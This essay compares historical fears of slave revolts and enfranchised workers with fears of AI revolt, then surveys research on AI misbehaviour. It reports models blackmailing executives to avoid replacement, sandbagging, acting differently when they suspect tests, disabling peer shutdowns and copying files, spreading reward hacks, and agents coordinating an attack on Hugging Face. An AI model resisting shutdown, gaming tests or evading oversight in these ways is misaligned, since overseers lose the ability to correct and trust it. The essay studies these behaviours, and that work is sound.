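Slaveholders in the United States spent the following decades looking for signs of another Haiti. In 1822 a court in Charleston, South Carolina, concluded that it had uncovered a planned revolt. It had 35 Black men hanged and sentenced others to be sent abroad. Their supposed leader was Denmark Vesey, a Black carpenter who had bought his freedom. According to the traditional account, thousands of slaves had pledged to capture the city's weapons, burn the town, kill the white inhabitants and sail to Haiti. No attack took place, so nearly everything historians know about the plan comes from the court that convicted the men.

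Most historians accepted the court's account until 2001, when Michael Johnson of Johns Hopkins University argued that there had been no slave conspiracy. He believed that the judges and a few terrified witnesses had created it together. By his count, six arrested men supplied more than 90% of the testimony in the July trials. The arrested men who testified most were exiled instead of hanged, while most of those who hanged had said little or nothing. Governor Thomas Bennett complained that one of the main witnesses had based his hope of survival on "the number of convictions he could make".

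Johnson also showed how the testimony changed. Monday Gell, another main witness, first said he had kept no list of rebels and knew nothing about any weapons. Ten days later, after the court had twice postponed his execution, he remembered six pikes and a list of about 40 names. Officials had put him in a cell with another condemned man, hoping to learn more. They never found a stockpile of weapons or a list.

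Johnson described an 1819 Vermont case to show how far frightened people will go. Two brothers were suspected of murdering their brother-in-law, and one eventually wrote a detailed confession, including how he had buried the body and later dug it up. The jury convicted both. Their lawyer then found the brother-in-law alive on a farm in New Jersey.

The court also had a reputation to protect, and a larger conspiracy made its first executions look more justified. According to The Nation's *Denmark Vesey*, the court arrested 82 more suspects and ordered 29 more executions after a US Supreme Court justice criticised it publicly and the governor criticised it privately.

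In *Power and Confession* (2011), the historian James O'Neil Spady replied by applying Johnson's standards to the earliest reports. Two enslaved men, George Wilson and Joe LaRoche, had told Wilson's master about a planned rising. Neither was under arrest, so they lacked the motive to lie that Johnson found in the later witnesses. They accused Rolla Bennett, one of the governor's slaves. The governor paid for a lawyer, who called four witnesses against LaRoche, but none of them knew of any grudge LaRoche might have held. LaRoche also made the dangerous admission to the court that he would have joined the rising under certain conditions. Spady adds that the two men's story confirmed an earlier report from a third slave.

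This is fairly good evidence that Rolla Bennett was recruiting for a rising. It is much weaker evidence of how large the rising would have been, because LaRoche and Wilson could only repeat what Bennett had told them, and as a recruiter he had good reason to exaggerate. He had said that men from Haiti and Africa would come to help, and that the legislature had already freed the slaves, which was untrue.

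In his later book *Take Freedom*, Spady concludes that hundreds of people probably supported the plan, according to Broomall (2026) in *Book Review*. They meant to cross the Ashley River at night and seize the weapons in the main guardhouse, and they chose two possible dates by the phases of the moon. Spady presents Vesey as one leader among several. He also compared handwriting to identify the clerk who made the surviving copies of the trial record, and he found the copies reliable, according to Civil War Monitor's *Take Freedom (2026)*. In Charleston City Paper's *A new book argues Denmark Vesey was not the sole leader*, Spady says that Governor Bennett hired this clerk. Bennett did not deny that there was a plan, but he considered the evidence against his own slaves very thin.

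Spady has a good answer to anyone who suspects that the court forged its records, but even accurate records would contain false testimony if frightened witnesses made it up. *Foreshadowing Vesey* notes that Johnson's other critics, Robert Paquette and Douglas Egerton, stress the confessions that some men made after their convictions. Those men had less to gain by lying, although they may still have hoped for a reprieve.

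Some people in Charleston were probably planning a revolt, but nobody can say with confidence how many would have joined, whether it would have succeeded or how many people the rebels would have killed. The people who feared the plot collected nearly all the evidence for it and then hanged most of the men who could have corrected them. The condemned men's silence doesn't show whether they were guilty, since both an innocent man and a loyal conspirator would have had reason to keep quiet.

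### Letting go in the Caribbean

In Haiti and Charleston, masters were still holding people in slavery or trying to re-enslave them. Only emancipation could show what would happen when masters let them go, a step Jefferson had compared to releasing a wolf.

Britain's law abolishing slavery took effect on 1 August 1834 and covered about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. Planters had predicted bloodshed and economic ruin, and they had recent reason to worry. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica had stopped work, and many had burned estates. But freedom brought no general rising. People mostly celebrated it in church, although an unarmed crowd in Trinidad protested that it was incomplete. The law required freed people to go on working for their old masters for several years as "apprentices", mostly without pay. The colonies ended this arrangement in 1838, again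 without a massacre.

The planters' economic fears were more accurate. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half within a few years of full freedom, as many people left the estates to farm their own land. In Barbados, where there was little spare land, most people had to keep working for the planters, and output did not collapse. The planters stood to lose control over labour, and how much they lost depended on whether workers had an alternative. Parliament reduced the owners' losses by paying them £20 million in compensation, but paid the freed people nothing.

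The most serious violence came a generation later. In October 1865 a crowd at Morant Bay in Jamaica, angry about poverty and unfair courts, clashed with a militia and killed 18 people. The governor declared martial law, and his forces killed more than 400. Jamaica's assembly then voted to abolish itself and accept direct rule from London, partly because its members feared that Black voters, whom they considered inferior, would one day control it.

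### The Christmas scare of 1865

White people in the American South had panicked at Christmas before, in December 1856, when a rumour of revolt spread through the region. In Nashville the city council banned Black schools, Black preaching and gatherings of Black people after sunset. James Thomas, a Black barber who fled to Illinois, wrote that he had no doubt the rumour was false, and that because of it a few people were hanged and a few thousand whipped. AAIHS's *Ghosts of Slavery's Christmas* also quotes a January 1857 editorial that reassured white readers that Haiti's was the only slave insurrection in the New World ever to have succeeded.

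Slaveholders had political reasons to spread such fears. The historian Matthew Clavin told History News Network that slaveholders exaggerated the threat from abolitionists "on purpose", to unite white southerners. They also claimed that slaves were content, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that slaves were always about to revolt.

By December 1865 the South had lost the Civil War and slavery was over. Many freed people hoped that the government would give them land at Christmas. White people spread rumours that if it did not, Black people would rise together, kill them and take their property. *The Politics of Terror* (De Vries, 2015) describes how the colonel in command in north-western Louisiana told his superiors that the scare had no foundation. Officers who investigated similar rumours elsewhere all reported that Black people had no intention of taking up arms. Christmas passed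 without a rising, and most freed people accepted that they would have to work for landowners.

The federal inspector for Louisiana went further and accused white people of inventing the danger to excuse their own attacks. Another officer thought white people sincerely feared a danger that did not exist. Both officials could have been right, about different people. The historian Dan Carter, who studied the scare across the South, called the expected race war "a drama of the imagination".

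The fear did a great deal of harm whether or not it was sincere. White militias used it to disarm Black people. The army tried to correct freed people's mistaken belief about land but made no similar effort to correct white people's mistaken belief about an uprising. De Vries thinks this muted response taught conservative whites that they could persecute Black people and their white allies with almost no punishment. Meanwhile, state governments were passing the Black Codes, laws that left freed people not far above slavery. Southern leaders also described riots as Black aggression, including one in Alexandria, Virginia, according to *December 29, 1865* from Baptists and the American Civil War.

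White people's private papers also show fears other than being killed, such as losing their position above black people. Henry Hyams, a former lieutenant governor of Louisiana, wrote that he could accept the loss of property but not the "degradation of being sunk even below the negro". Mary Rives, who ran a plantation, complained that freed people would not work as they had under slavery. She left within six months of the surrender because she "could not stay with the negroes".

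This fear of losing position partly came true. Black men in the South began to gain the vote in 1867, and about 2,000 of them held public office over the next decade. But freed people did not massacre their former owners or take their land. White southerners' loss of position was temporary, because they used violence and fraud to drive most Black officeholders from power.

### Robert Lowe and the new voters

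Britain's Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns and roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, to about two million. The debate about it is a useful comparison because the fear was almost entirely about losing position, and hardly anyone expected the new voters to kill the old ones.

Robert Lowe, a Liberal member of parliament, was the best-known opponent of reform. He described poorer voters as ignorant, easily bribed and violent. In 1866 he also argued that once working men had the vote, they could use their existing trade unions to vote as a bloc against the country's institutions and property. Someone could share this fear without holding the workers in contempt, because they outnumbered the rich and could outvote them if they coordinated.

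For a long time nothing of the kind happened. The Conservatives won the 1874 election, which also sent the first two working men to parliament. Workers did use their influence to gain legal protection for unions and strikes, so employers lost some power. But income tax fell from sixpence in the pound (2.5%) in 1868 to twopence (less than 1%) in 1874. Lowe was in charge of the country's finances for most of that period.

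Studies of taxation and spending suggest that his reasoning was too simple. In *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales* (2010), Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found that as the local franchise widened, towns at first spent less on amenities that affected health, and only later spent more. The first people to gain the vote were often small ratepayers who disliked paying for drains. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that wider suffrage did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich, and that governments raised them mainly to fight mass wars.

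Lowe's defenders can point out that taxes on the rich rose steeply in the twentieth century, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that the reforms did lead to redistribution. They also think that elites widened the vote because they feared revolution. If so, the rich may have lost less by giving way than they would have by refusing. Even if the reforms did lead to redistribution, the new voters took only part of the income of the rich, through parliament and over several decades, and left them alive and mostly still rich.

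### What repression hides

These cases support neither the claim that masters had nothing to fear nor the claim that freeing people or giving them votes leads to slaughter. In several of the violent episodes, the frightened side killed far more people than it lost.

| Episode | Deaths among masters, colonists or officials | Deaths among the people they feared |
|---|---|---|
| Murder of Pedanius, 61 CE | 1 | About 400 |
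| Jamaican revolt, 1831–32 | About 14 | More than 500, most of them by execution |
| Charleston, 1822 | None | 35 |
| Morant Bay, 1865 | 18 | More than 400 |
| Haiti, 1802–04 | Thousands of colonists, as well as tens of thousands of French troops | Many thousands |

A supporter of repression could answer that the figures in the middle column are low *because* of those in the last one, and that hundreds of white people might have died if Charleston's court had waited. This reply can't be dismissed, but it is hard to test because the number of observed revolts depends both on how often people want to revolt and on how often those people are able to. A rate of 2% could mean that 2% wanted to revolt and nothing stopped them, or that all of them wanted to and precautions stopped 98%. The second explanation is much closer to the truth for slave ships. The first fits Christmas 1865 better, since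 officers looked for a plan to revolt and found none.

The best test of whether only force restrained people is what they do when that force weakens. Emancipation did not lead to massacres in the British Caribbean or the American South, as it probably would have if fear of punishment had been all that kept slaves from killing their masters. The Southern case is especially strong evidence because about 180,000 Black men, many of them recently enslaved, had served in the Union army. Armed Black troops marched into Richmond, the Confederate capital, in April 1865 and did not massacre its residents.

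Emancipation is an imperfect test because it weakened the masters' control but removed much of the reason to revolt. The soldiers in Richmond were also under military discipline, and British troops and magistrates remained in the Caribbean. The peace after emancipation shows that freed people were not waiting for a chance to kill, but it doesn't show what they would have done if they had gained weapons while still enslaved, or if their masters had tried to enslave them again. Haiti provides evidence on that question.

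## Whether current AI systems show the motives and solidarity the comparison assumes

People who compare AI with feared subordinates tend to assume that AI systems act from something like a grievance, and that they would side with one another against people. Researchers can test both assumptions by putting the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail and counting how often it misbehaves. Historians of Haiti have to rely on letters, memoirs and newspapers to work out why Dessalines's soldiers killed, and they can't rerun 1804 without Napoleon's invasion to see what would have changed.

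### Models facing replacement

The best-known evidence on motive comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. The researchers gave 16 leading models harmless business goals at fictional companies and let them read and send email. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a newer system. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. In a more extreme scenario, some models let a fictional executive die.

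A model that resorts to blackmail behaves much like a servant who threatens his master before the master can sell him. But a model could do this for several reasons, and its behavior in other situations would depend on which one applies.

| Possible motive | Replacement, with no assigned goal | Goal conflict, with no replacement | Bad treatment, with nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving its assigned goal | No harm | Harm | No harm |
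| Staying in operation | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Grievance | Harm, if it resents being replaced | Harm, if it resents the new orders | Harm |

Lynch and colleagues tested the first two situations and found harmful behaviour in both, so neither the assigned goal nor staying in operation alone explains all of it. When the researchers removed the threat and the conflict, the models behaved well, according to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's summary of the study. The researchers did not test the third situation, which would best distinguish a grievance from the other motives. DLA Piper also reports that the models acknowledged in their written reasoning that the actions were unethical, then weighed them against what was at stake. That sounds more like calculation than indignation, but it doesn't rule out resentment, since resentful people also calculate.

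Later work suggests that the assigned goal mattered a great deal. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that the earlier results came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had likewise found that the goals in a prompt strongly influenced how often GPT-5 deceived people. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes the model deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid losing abilities that would serve a long-term goal. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behavior, even in a model that feels no resentment.

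### When a model suspects a test

The 96% blackmail rate comes from a scenario that Lynch and colleagues built so that harmful behaviour was the only way for the model to avoid replacement. They also put the damaging secret where the model would find it. Real offices offer other options, such as raising an objection. The study is good evidence that models will sometimes blackmail people to avoid replacement, but the 96% rate is a poor estimate of how often they would do so in a real office.

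Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. Slaveholders had a similar difficulty when they asked the people they enslaved about being content, because the answer depended on who was asking.

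A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse, so test results are not necessarily a lower limit on the danger. OpenAI has described one way this could happen, in which a model correctly recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. OpenAI's researchers also found that some models reasoned so elaborately about how people might be judging them that it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was in a test.

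### What models write about their own training

If an AI system had a grievance, it might appear in what the system writes about the people who train it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes reasoned about its training unprompted. They noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary tests, none of which mentioned training or future models. GLM-5.3 would reason, for example, that if it did something wrong now, training might reinforce the action and make it more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

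Højmark and Newman find this worrying because a model could use the same reasoning to fake good behaviour during training and so keep bad goals. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted it to have, unlike a rebel hiding from a master's influence.

OpenAI found similar reasoning in one of its internal models during training. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered the effect and went ahead anyway. Some of its outputs included requests for the developers to exclude them from the training data or give the attempt a negative reward. These requests fit the comparison poorly, because an aggrieved servant would be unlikely to request punishment to avoid forming a bad habit.

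These examples do not prove loyalty either. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of an earlier habit, formed in training, of working out what would earn a reward. A model that had learned to seek approval might write something conscientious about its training because it expected the developers to like it. Such reasoning is also only occasional, and researchers picked the examples out of many transcripts. The examples do show that models reasoning about their own position without prompting do not always sound like the rebellious robots in *R.U.R.*

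### Whether stories about AI change how AI behaves

Marks and colleagues suspected that models pick up ideas from stories about AI takeover, which researchers can test by changing the text used to train them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on texts containing different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Adding made-up documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their score on a measure of misbehaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, so a much larger model might respond differently.

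A second piece of evidence comes from a model that Anthropic researchers trained in settings where it learned to cheat. It then began to misbehave in other ways. Adding a single line to the training instructions that told the model this cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the researchers hypothesized that the model had learned from its training text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad behaviour, so when it cheated, it began to act like the sort of AI that cheats. In some tests, they also saw signs that earlier research papers about deceptive AI had influenced its behaviour.

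So far, this supports the fear that writing about dangerous AI can help to produce it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) shows that writing about AI can also improve its behaviour. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wanted Claude to act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

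The last result should make people careful about all such scores, because a model can learn to pass a test without changing how it behaves in other situations. None of these studies isolated the effect of stories in which AI revolts because people have enslaved it, and stories about cold, indifferent machines might do as much harm. If stories matter this much, though, developers can choose the books their models learn from, a degree of control that no slaveholder had over enslaved people.

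### Whether AI systems are a natural coalition

Even a resentful AI would be much less dangerous alone than in a united group. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who defended Hanson against Carlsmith, thinks people take this unity for granted more often than any other part of the usual story. He takes Hanson's accusation that people are othering AI to include treating AIs as a homogeneous group, as prejudiced people often treat foreigners.

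Barnett compares AI systems with clever people. If all the clever people in the world united, they could probably defeat everybody else. They don't, because they hardly think of themselves as a group and have little to gain from acting as one. They have different employers, countries, families and opinions. Barnett expects the same of AI systems, so future struggles for power would divide people and AI systems along lines other than human versus AI. Many stories of AI takeover would then fail at an early step, because they treat all the world's AI systems as a single agent.

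The analogy with clever people is a good corrective, but they differ from AI systems in relevant ways. No sharp line separates clever people from everyone else, and wherever one drew it, most would have friends and relatives on the other side. The law does not treat clever people as a separate class, whereas all AI systems are property. Salib and Goldstein's model, which treats "AIs" as one player, is more plausible if being property gives AI systems a common interest.

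Copies of one model are the AI systems most likely to share an aim, but Barnett could answer that copies often work for rivals. Two copies might represent opposite sides of a lawsuit, and each would try to win. They could still cooperate on any deeper aim they shared.

A takeover also doesn't require all AI systems to unite. The Mamluks feuded with each other and still seized power. Still, Barnett's argument shows that anyone who predicts a united revolt has to explain what would unite the rebels. Experiments can test two possible causes, loyalty to other AI systems and a tendency to copy what they do.

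### Models that protect other models

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested the first of these in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave a model a job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or clearing files from a server. If it did the job honestly, the company would shut the other model down. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown. Company documents or the model's own stored notes described how well the two had worked together.

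All eight models in the study sometimes protected a partner model. They raised its grades, disabled the shutdown process or copied its files to another machine, and some behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Models protected uncooperative partners too, though less often. Having a partner also made most models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a partner and 1% of trials without one.

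These numbers seem to support the idea of a common front. The researchers suggested that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They also considered role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that the models had applied too broadly. Kahn adds that Anthropic tells Claude it will try to preserve the files of retired models, which might give Claude the idea that deleting a model is serious. Song said her team did not know the cause.

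If models protected one another out of solidarity as AI systems, they should protect an AI more readily than a human. Song's team had not tested this when she spoke to Kahn. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested it on four models. The replication kept the working relationship the same but replaced the AI partner with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low grade. It found no significant difference in how much the models bent the rules for the human and for the AI.

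This result, the most useful in the group, suggests that the models were reluctant to harm any colleague, particularly one who had treated them well. A manager who inflates a friend's performance review does the same thing, and is not rebelling by doing so. On this evidence, the behaviour does not amount to AI systems siding with each other against humans. It is still a problem for anyone who wants one AI to supervise another, because a supervisor that spares everyone is no use.

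The sample was fairly small, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, so it could have missed a modest preference for AI. The replication found effects in the same direction as the original study in most scenarios, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter and her colleagues reran that model with the same set-up, their results differed from those they had published. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Within one family of models, larger ones generally protected their partners less. More time to reason raised the rate for Gemini and lowered it for two other models. These studies are therefore a poor basis for predicting how the next generation will behave.

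Most of the models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would shut a partner down, called it unethical and said the partner deserved an appeal. Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances* quotes a Gemini 3 model that copied another model to safety and then told the researchers, "I will not be the one to execute that command." It described the other model as a "high-trust, high-performing asset". That is an odd way to speak of a comrade, and sounds more like a manager defending good equipment, or perhaps a model making an argument it expected to persuade a company.

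### Cheating that spreads

AI systems could also act together without any loyalty, simply because each copied the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so honest code failed it. The agent could accept the failure or report the fault, but it was instructed not to pass the test by a trick. Doing so is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

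Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

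An agent might copy a teammate's cheat out of loyalty, because it took the cheat's acceptance as permission, or because it had learned a method that worked. Vaid changed one detail at a time, which makes it possible to compare these explanations.

| Change | Share cheating without it | Share cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The cheater recommended the cheat to the team | 64% | 63% |
| An honest agent warned the team | 64% | 21% |
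| A note stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

The cheater's recommendation made no difference, though a loyal group ought to respond to a member's encouragement. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating by two-thirds. Permission clearly mattered. After reading that the system accepted any code that passed the tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen another agent do so. Having a method to copy probably mattered too, since many agents copied even cheats that had been rejected. One result fits loyalty slightly better, because all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

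The agents behaved more like new employees who see colleagues pad their expenses and get reimbursed than like conspirators. Such a group can do a lot of damage even if its members don't care about one another. The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

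The models also differed. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If the tendency varies this much between companies' models, it does not come from being an AI. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary work.

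A Google DeepMind study of 100 AI agents working on mathematical proofs gives some support to Barnett's view that AI systems would divide. One agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and others learned it from a shared library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the system automatically added every accepted proof to the library. tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats, but the false proofs still spread because the system rewarded them.

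### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against people's wishes arose in a cybersecurity evaluation, not a study of loyalty. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart began to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

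Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. They wanted a passing score anyway, and they wrongly believed that a program would read their transcripts to check how they got it. The investigators had an AI model classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
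|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The list does not include resentment of people or a wish for freedom. The agents seem to have attacked a company to do better in an exam. Their attempts to tamper with records were also aimed at the scoring program. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. The agents' behavior is much more like that of Wiener's machine that wins by the scoring rules than like a slave revolt.

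The evidence of solidarity is harder to dismiss. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and to get information for the rest, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective." Every captive on a slave ship had a reason to let someone else take the first risk, but these agents often volunteered, and the investigators saw little sign that any tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

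Some of this self-sacrifice involved little loss, because many of the volunteers were near the end of their time or believed they had already spoiled their own score. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one wrote before agreeing. Others hesitated, and fellow agents pressed them to keep their promises. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, they may have applied that habit where nobody wanted it.

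The case counts against one part of Barnett's argument. Hundreds of agents formed a working coalition within days, with coordinators, a division of labour and rules for vetoing one another's plans. But about 95% of them were copies of a single research model, and they faced the same obstacle. Copies with a common problem would be expected to form a coalition even if AI systems in general had no fellow feeling, so the case provides little evidence about whether models from rival companies would unite. Even the copies quarrelled and worried about impersonators, and some began to sign their messages to prove who had sent them.

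Hardly any agents dissented. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger because it considered this manipulation. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they could see no way to do it. In Charleston, by contrast, two enslaved men reported the planned uprising to a master.

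This near-unanimity may partly be a selection effect. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 found the messages. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find them unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. More honest agents would mostly never have learned there was anything to report. DeepMind's agents all used one library, which may be why so many whistleblowers turned up there.

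Another difficulty is that Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had no time to check its table of reasons carefully. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. The finding that the agents bore people no ill will would be more convincing if it depended less on a model that may have been biased in the agents' favor.

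### Words of feeling

When one of the agents discovered the others' messages, it wrote, "OH MY GOD!" A person who wrote that would be excited, and Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as expressing excitement. But the agents learned to write from people, who write such things when they find they are not alone, so they might have written the same words whether or not they felt anything. The absence of angry words is equally inconclusive, because a model could have learned not to complain.

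Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its actions, and therefore gives more weight to the experiments that changed a label and counted the results. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the internal pattern that appeared when someone told it that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the result is consistent with the model treating acceptance as a kind of permission.

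Researchers could look for a pattern connected with resentment in the same way, and compare models that people had treated well with models they had treated badly. Finding one would be a useful warning, but it would not settle whether the model felt wronged, since a model also needs some representation of resentment to write a convincing Radius. Whether the model felt wronged matters less for safety than for Dihal's argument about justified revolt.

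## How much a historical comparison can prove, and why it persuades

Unlike experiments on current models, the history of slaves, soldiers and new voters is evidence about people, not machines. Anyone who uses it to predict what machines will do needs a reason to think that what happened with people will also happen with machines. Philosophers of science have long studied this kind of reasoning, mostly with examples from physics and biology, and their tests work fairly well on arguments that compare AI with human subordinates.

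### What makes an analogy good

Counting the resemblances between two things doesn't show how likely they are to share another property. John Stuart Mill thought that two things that agreed in nine out of ten known properties had a 90% chance of agreeing in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why this fails. A thing has no definite number of properties, because one can always split or merge them. For example, masters and AI companies both own their workers, give them orders and keep what they earn, which could count as one resemblance or three. Many resemblances are also irrelevant. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines, but the fact that swans of one colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

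The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements for analogies in 1966. The two cases must resemble each other in ways people can observe. In the source case, the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome. The target case must not be known to lack any feature essential to that connection. Physicists once productively modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, but then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. On Hesse's account, that discovery made the analogy unacceptable, however many other resemblances remained.

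Paul Bartha relaxed these requirements in 2010, because some good analogies would fail them. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its noise. He predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. Bartha therefore asks for two things:

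- **Prior association.** In the source case, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. It is usually a cause, but it can also be a strong correlation or a mathematical proof.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference would prevent it.

Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Bartha makes a similarly modest claim for analogy. An argument that passes his tests shows that its conclusion deserves investigation, but not how probable it is.

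A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but cold also makes life harder. The analogy therefore supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars now. Similarly, an AI system under constant guard resembles a captive on a slave ship more closely than an unguarded system does, but it is less likely to take control of anything.

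### Testing one argument from each side

A simple argument for dismissing the fear of AI might be that white Southerners expected freed people to revolt at Christmas 1865 and no revolt came, so the AI revolt people now expect probably won't come either.

In each of these cases, a powerful group was afraid and the outcome was peace. But the peace held because freed people had no plan to rise, not because others feared them, so the argument fails Bartha's first condition. A defender could base the comparison on the freed people's peaceful aims instead, but would then have to show that AI systems also have peaceful aims, and the events of 1865 are no evidence of that.

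The argument works better as a debunking one. If rumour and self-interest produce the fear of AI, as they produced the scare of 1865, that fear is poor evidence of danger. This version meets the first condition, but the two cases are known to differ. Army officers found no plot in 1865, whereas hundreds of AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Some of the present fear therefore rests on what AI systems have done. The argument still counts against any part of the fear that comes from films.

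An equally simple argument for taking the fear seriously might use Egypt. Al-Salih trained and armed his soldiers, and they killed his heir and took the country. People are training AI systems and giving them power, so AI systems may take control from people.

As it stands, this argument also relies on the wrong features. Al-Salih trained and armed his soldiers for years and still died as sultan. The argument would have to include counterparts, in the case of AI, to the conditions that his heir, Turanshah, faced.

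| What led to the killing | Possible counterpart in AI | Known difference |
|---|---|---|
| Turanshah threatened to remove the commanders | Developers retire models and retrain them | In tests, harmful reactions became very rare when prompts did not stress the model's goal |
| The commanders shared a patron and an interest | Many copies of one model can coordinate, and some have | Developers can inspect and retrain copies, as no sultan could with his soldiers |
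| Turanshah had no loyal troops | People may come to rely on AI for their own defence | People still run the data centres and can cut the power |

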